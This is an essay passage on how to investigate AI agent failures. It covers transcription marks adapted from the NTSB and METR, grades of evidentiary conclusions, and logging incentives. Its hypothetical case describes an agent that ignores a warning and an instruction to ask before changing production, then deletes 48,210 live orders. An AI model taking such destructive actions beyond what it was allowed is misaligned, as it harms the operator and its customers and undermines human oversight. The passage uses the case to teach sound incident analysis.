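Careful transcription by a group doesn't help if someone later changes the transcript. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. According to *The Process* on erebus.co.nz, investigators trained in Washington to transcribe the recording and produced a single handwritten transcript, but the official accident report printed a significantly different one. The site also advises transcribers to avoid forming theories about the cause, because people can hear what they expect.

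*How textual priming can undermine legal safeguards*, from the University of Melbourne, describes an experiment by Fraser and Yuko Kinoshita in which listeners' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Agreement among listeners doesn't prove they are right if they all received the same suggestion. The case for group transcription seems to rest more on professional practice than on tests of its accuracy. For an agent's log, two people could interpret each ambiguous line separately and publish any disagreement.

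### Marking what is missing

The NTSB's cockpit transcripts have marks for words that nobody could make out, words the transcribers doubt and words they added. METR's marks cover paraphrased reasoning. Together they can be adapted to the logs of AI agents:

| Mark | Original meaning | Use in an agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| `*` | NTSB: unintelligible word | An entry that exists but is unreadable |
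| `( )` | NTSB: questionable insertion | A doubtful value, such as a reconstructed time |
| `[ ]` | NTSB: editorial insertion | The investigator's own note, including the reason for a gap |
| `---` | NTSB: break in continuity | Missing text or steps |
| `-?` | NTSB: unidentified voice | An action by an unknown person or agent |
| `@` | NTSB: nonpertinent word | Text that somebody removed on purpose |
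| `{ }` | METR: paraphrase | The same |
| `< >` | METR: uncertain meaning within a paraphrase | The same |

The NTSB has used different symbols for a break in continuity in different transcripts, so every transcript needs its own key. Marking unreadable entries (`*`) separately from deliberate redactions (`@`) is especially useful because they raise different questions. A consistent placeholder can also keep a redacted record easy to follow. When OpenAI withheld part of one agent's name, Wijk and colleagues replaced it with "[big]", so readers could still recognize the agent throughout their report.

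Suppose the shop's investigator has a log with no tool results for steps 2 and 3, an incomplete reply at step 6, and only the vendor's paraphrase of the agent's reasoning. An analysis agent has turned this into the tidy version on the left. The version on the right is faithful to the log:

| Faulty excerpt | Faithful excerpt |
|---|---|
| 10:02. Agent looks up the server. | Steps 2 and 3. `---` [The logger did not save the tool results.] |
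| 10:04. Agent connects to the production server. | Step 4, 10:04. The agent connects to db-04. [The shop's server list shows that db-04 held live orders. This log does not.] |
| No entry | Step 5, 10:05. The agent counts 48,210 orders. |
| 10:06. Agent dismisses safety warning. | Step 6, (10:06). The database replies that the server has active replicas `---` [The log breaks off here. The agent may have read more.] {The agent reasons that replicas are normal on a <shared> test server.} |
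| 10:07. Agent wipes live orders. | Step 7, 10:07. The agent deletes 48,210 orders, and the database reports success. |

Although every line of the faulty version is defensible, it doesn't show that tool results are missing, describes the server in terms the agent may never have seen, and presents an ambiguous remark as a verdict. The faithful version is longer and harder to read, so a report might put it in an appendix and link each statement in the main text to the relevant line.

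### Four grades of conclusion

Investigators also need a consistent way to say how much a record proves. Three of the following grades apply to an explanation and the fourth to a question:

- **Established:** the record contains direct evidence for the explanation and rules out every rival on the written list.
- **Supported:** the record fits this explanation better than its rivals, but at least one rival survives.
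- **Compatible:** the record fits this explanation, but it fits a rival equally well.
- **Undetermined:** no answer to the question is better than compatible.

How strongly a record supports explanation A over explanation B depends on the ratio *P*(*r* | A) ÷ *P*(*r* | B), where *r* is the record and each term is the probability of getting that record if the explanation is true. A ratio well above 1 supports A, and a ratio of 1 means the record favors neither. Investigators can rarely calculate these probabilities, but even a rough estimate requires them to consider what record they would expect if each explanation were true.

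The grades differ across three records of the shop's accident. The first is telemetry with tool names, times and statuses. The second is the transcript of steps 6 to 8, and the third is the full transcript with the history of the configuration file and the servers. In each case, the investigator also knows that 48,210 live orders are missing.

| Question | Telemetry | Steps 6 to 8 | Full transcript and histories |
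|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent delete the live orders? | Supported: a deletion succeeded at the right time, but its target is missing | Established: the number deleted matches the number lost | Established |
| Where did the wrong address come from? | Undetermined | Undetermined | Established: the stale file |
| Did the agent have an instruction to ask before changing production? | Undetermined | Undetermined | Established: it did |
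| Why did the agent go ahead after the warning? | Undetermined: even the warning is missing | Supported: it thought replicas were normal on a test server | Supported: the same reason |
| Would a clearer warning have stopped it? | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |

These grades assume that nobody forged the entries. Having the full transcript doesn't improve the last two answers, because an agent's written reasoning may not be what drove its decision, and only a replay could test the effect of a different warning.

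General knowledge can favour one explanation even when the record doesn't. Suppose 2% of the shop's "test" labels were stale, while the agent misread one address in 1,000. An investigator with only the telemetry could reasonably put the odds at about 20 to 1 that the file was at fault rather than the agent. The report should give those odds and explain where they come from, but the grade should remain "undetermined", because the odds reflect how often each error usually happens and the telemetry adds nothing to them.

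Investigators should state, with each conclusion, the finding that would overturn it. The conclusion about the stale file would change if the version history showed that the "test" entry listed db-11 when the agent opened it. An investigator who can't think of any such finding should check whether the conclusion is an assumption.

### When the operator benefits from the gap

A serious objection to this caution is that if investigators call a cause undetermined whenever evidence is missing, a company with poor logs may escape blame that a company with good logs would have to accept.

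Suppose good logs would show an operator to be at fault in three out of ten accidents, and each finding of fault would cost it $1 million on average. Keeping no logs would then save it an average of $300,000 per accident, if it escaped blame every time. A $20,000 penalty for poor records would be too small to make it keep good ones.

One response is to assume that the missing evidence would have counted against whoever failed to keep it. This gives people a reason to keep records, but it can produce a false account of the accident. Suppose the agent misread a correct file, but investigators blamed the file because the shop had kept no tool results. The shop would then repair the wrong thing. The assumption could also benefit a vendor whose model made the mistake, if its customer kept poor logs.

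A better answer is to make two separate findings. For the shop with only telemetry, they might read:

- **Cause:** The source of the wrong address is undetermined. A stale file and a misreading by the agent are both compatible with the record.
- **Records:** The shop's logger did not save tool results. The text of the file at step 3 would have distinguished the two explanations.

The second finding should also cover who chose the logging settings, whether a law, contract or company policy required more, and whether anyone deleted records after learning of the failure. A gap isn't always somebody's fault, since the shop may have accepted a software default or deleted a customer's data because the law required it. Destroying a transcript after the accident is much worse and can be evidence that someone had something to hide.

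US federal courts treat deliberate and careless loss of records differently. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. If the loss was careless, the judge can order no more than is necessary to make up for the harm it caused. The rule covers only records that a party should have preserved because it expected a lawsuit, so it doesn't apply to a tool result that nobody ever logged. Deterring failures to log requires a duty to keep records before anything goes wrong, with penalties that exceed the savings from not keeping them.

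Repairs can begin before the cause is known. The shop can correct its file, require human approval for bulk deletions and start saving tool results without knowing whether the file or the agent was wrong. Approval by someone who checks the server would guard against both mistakes, and the saved results would help the shop tell them apart next time.
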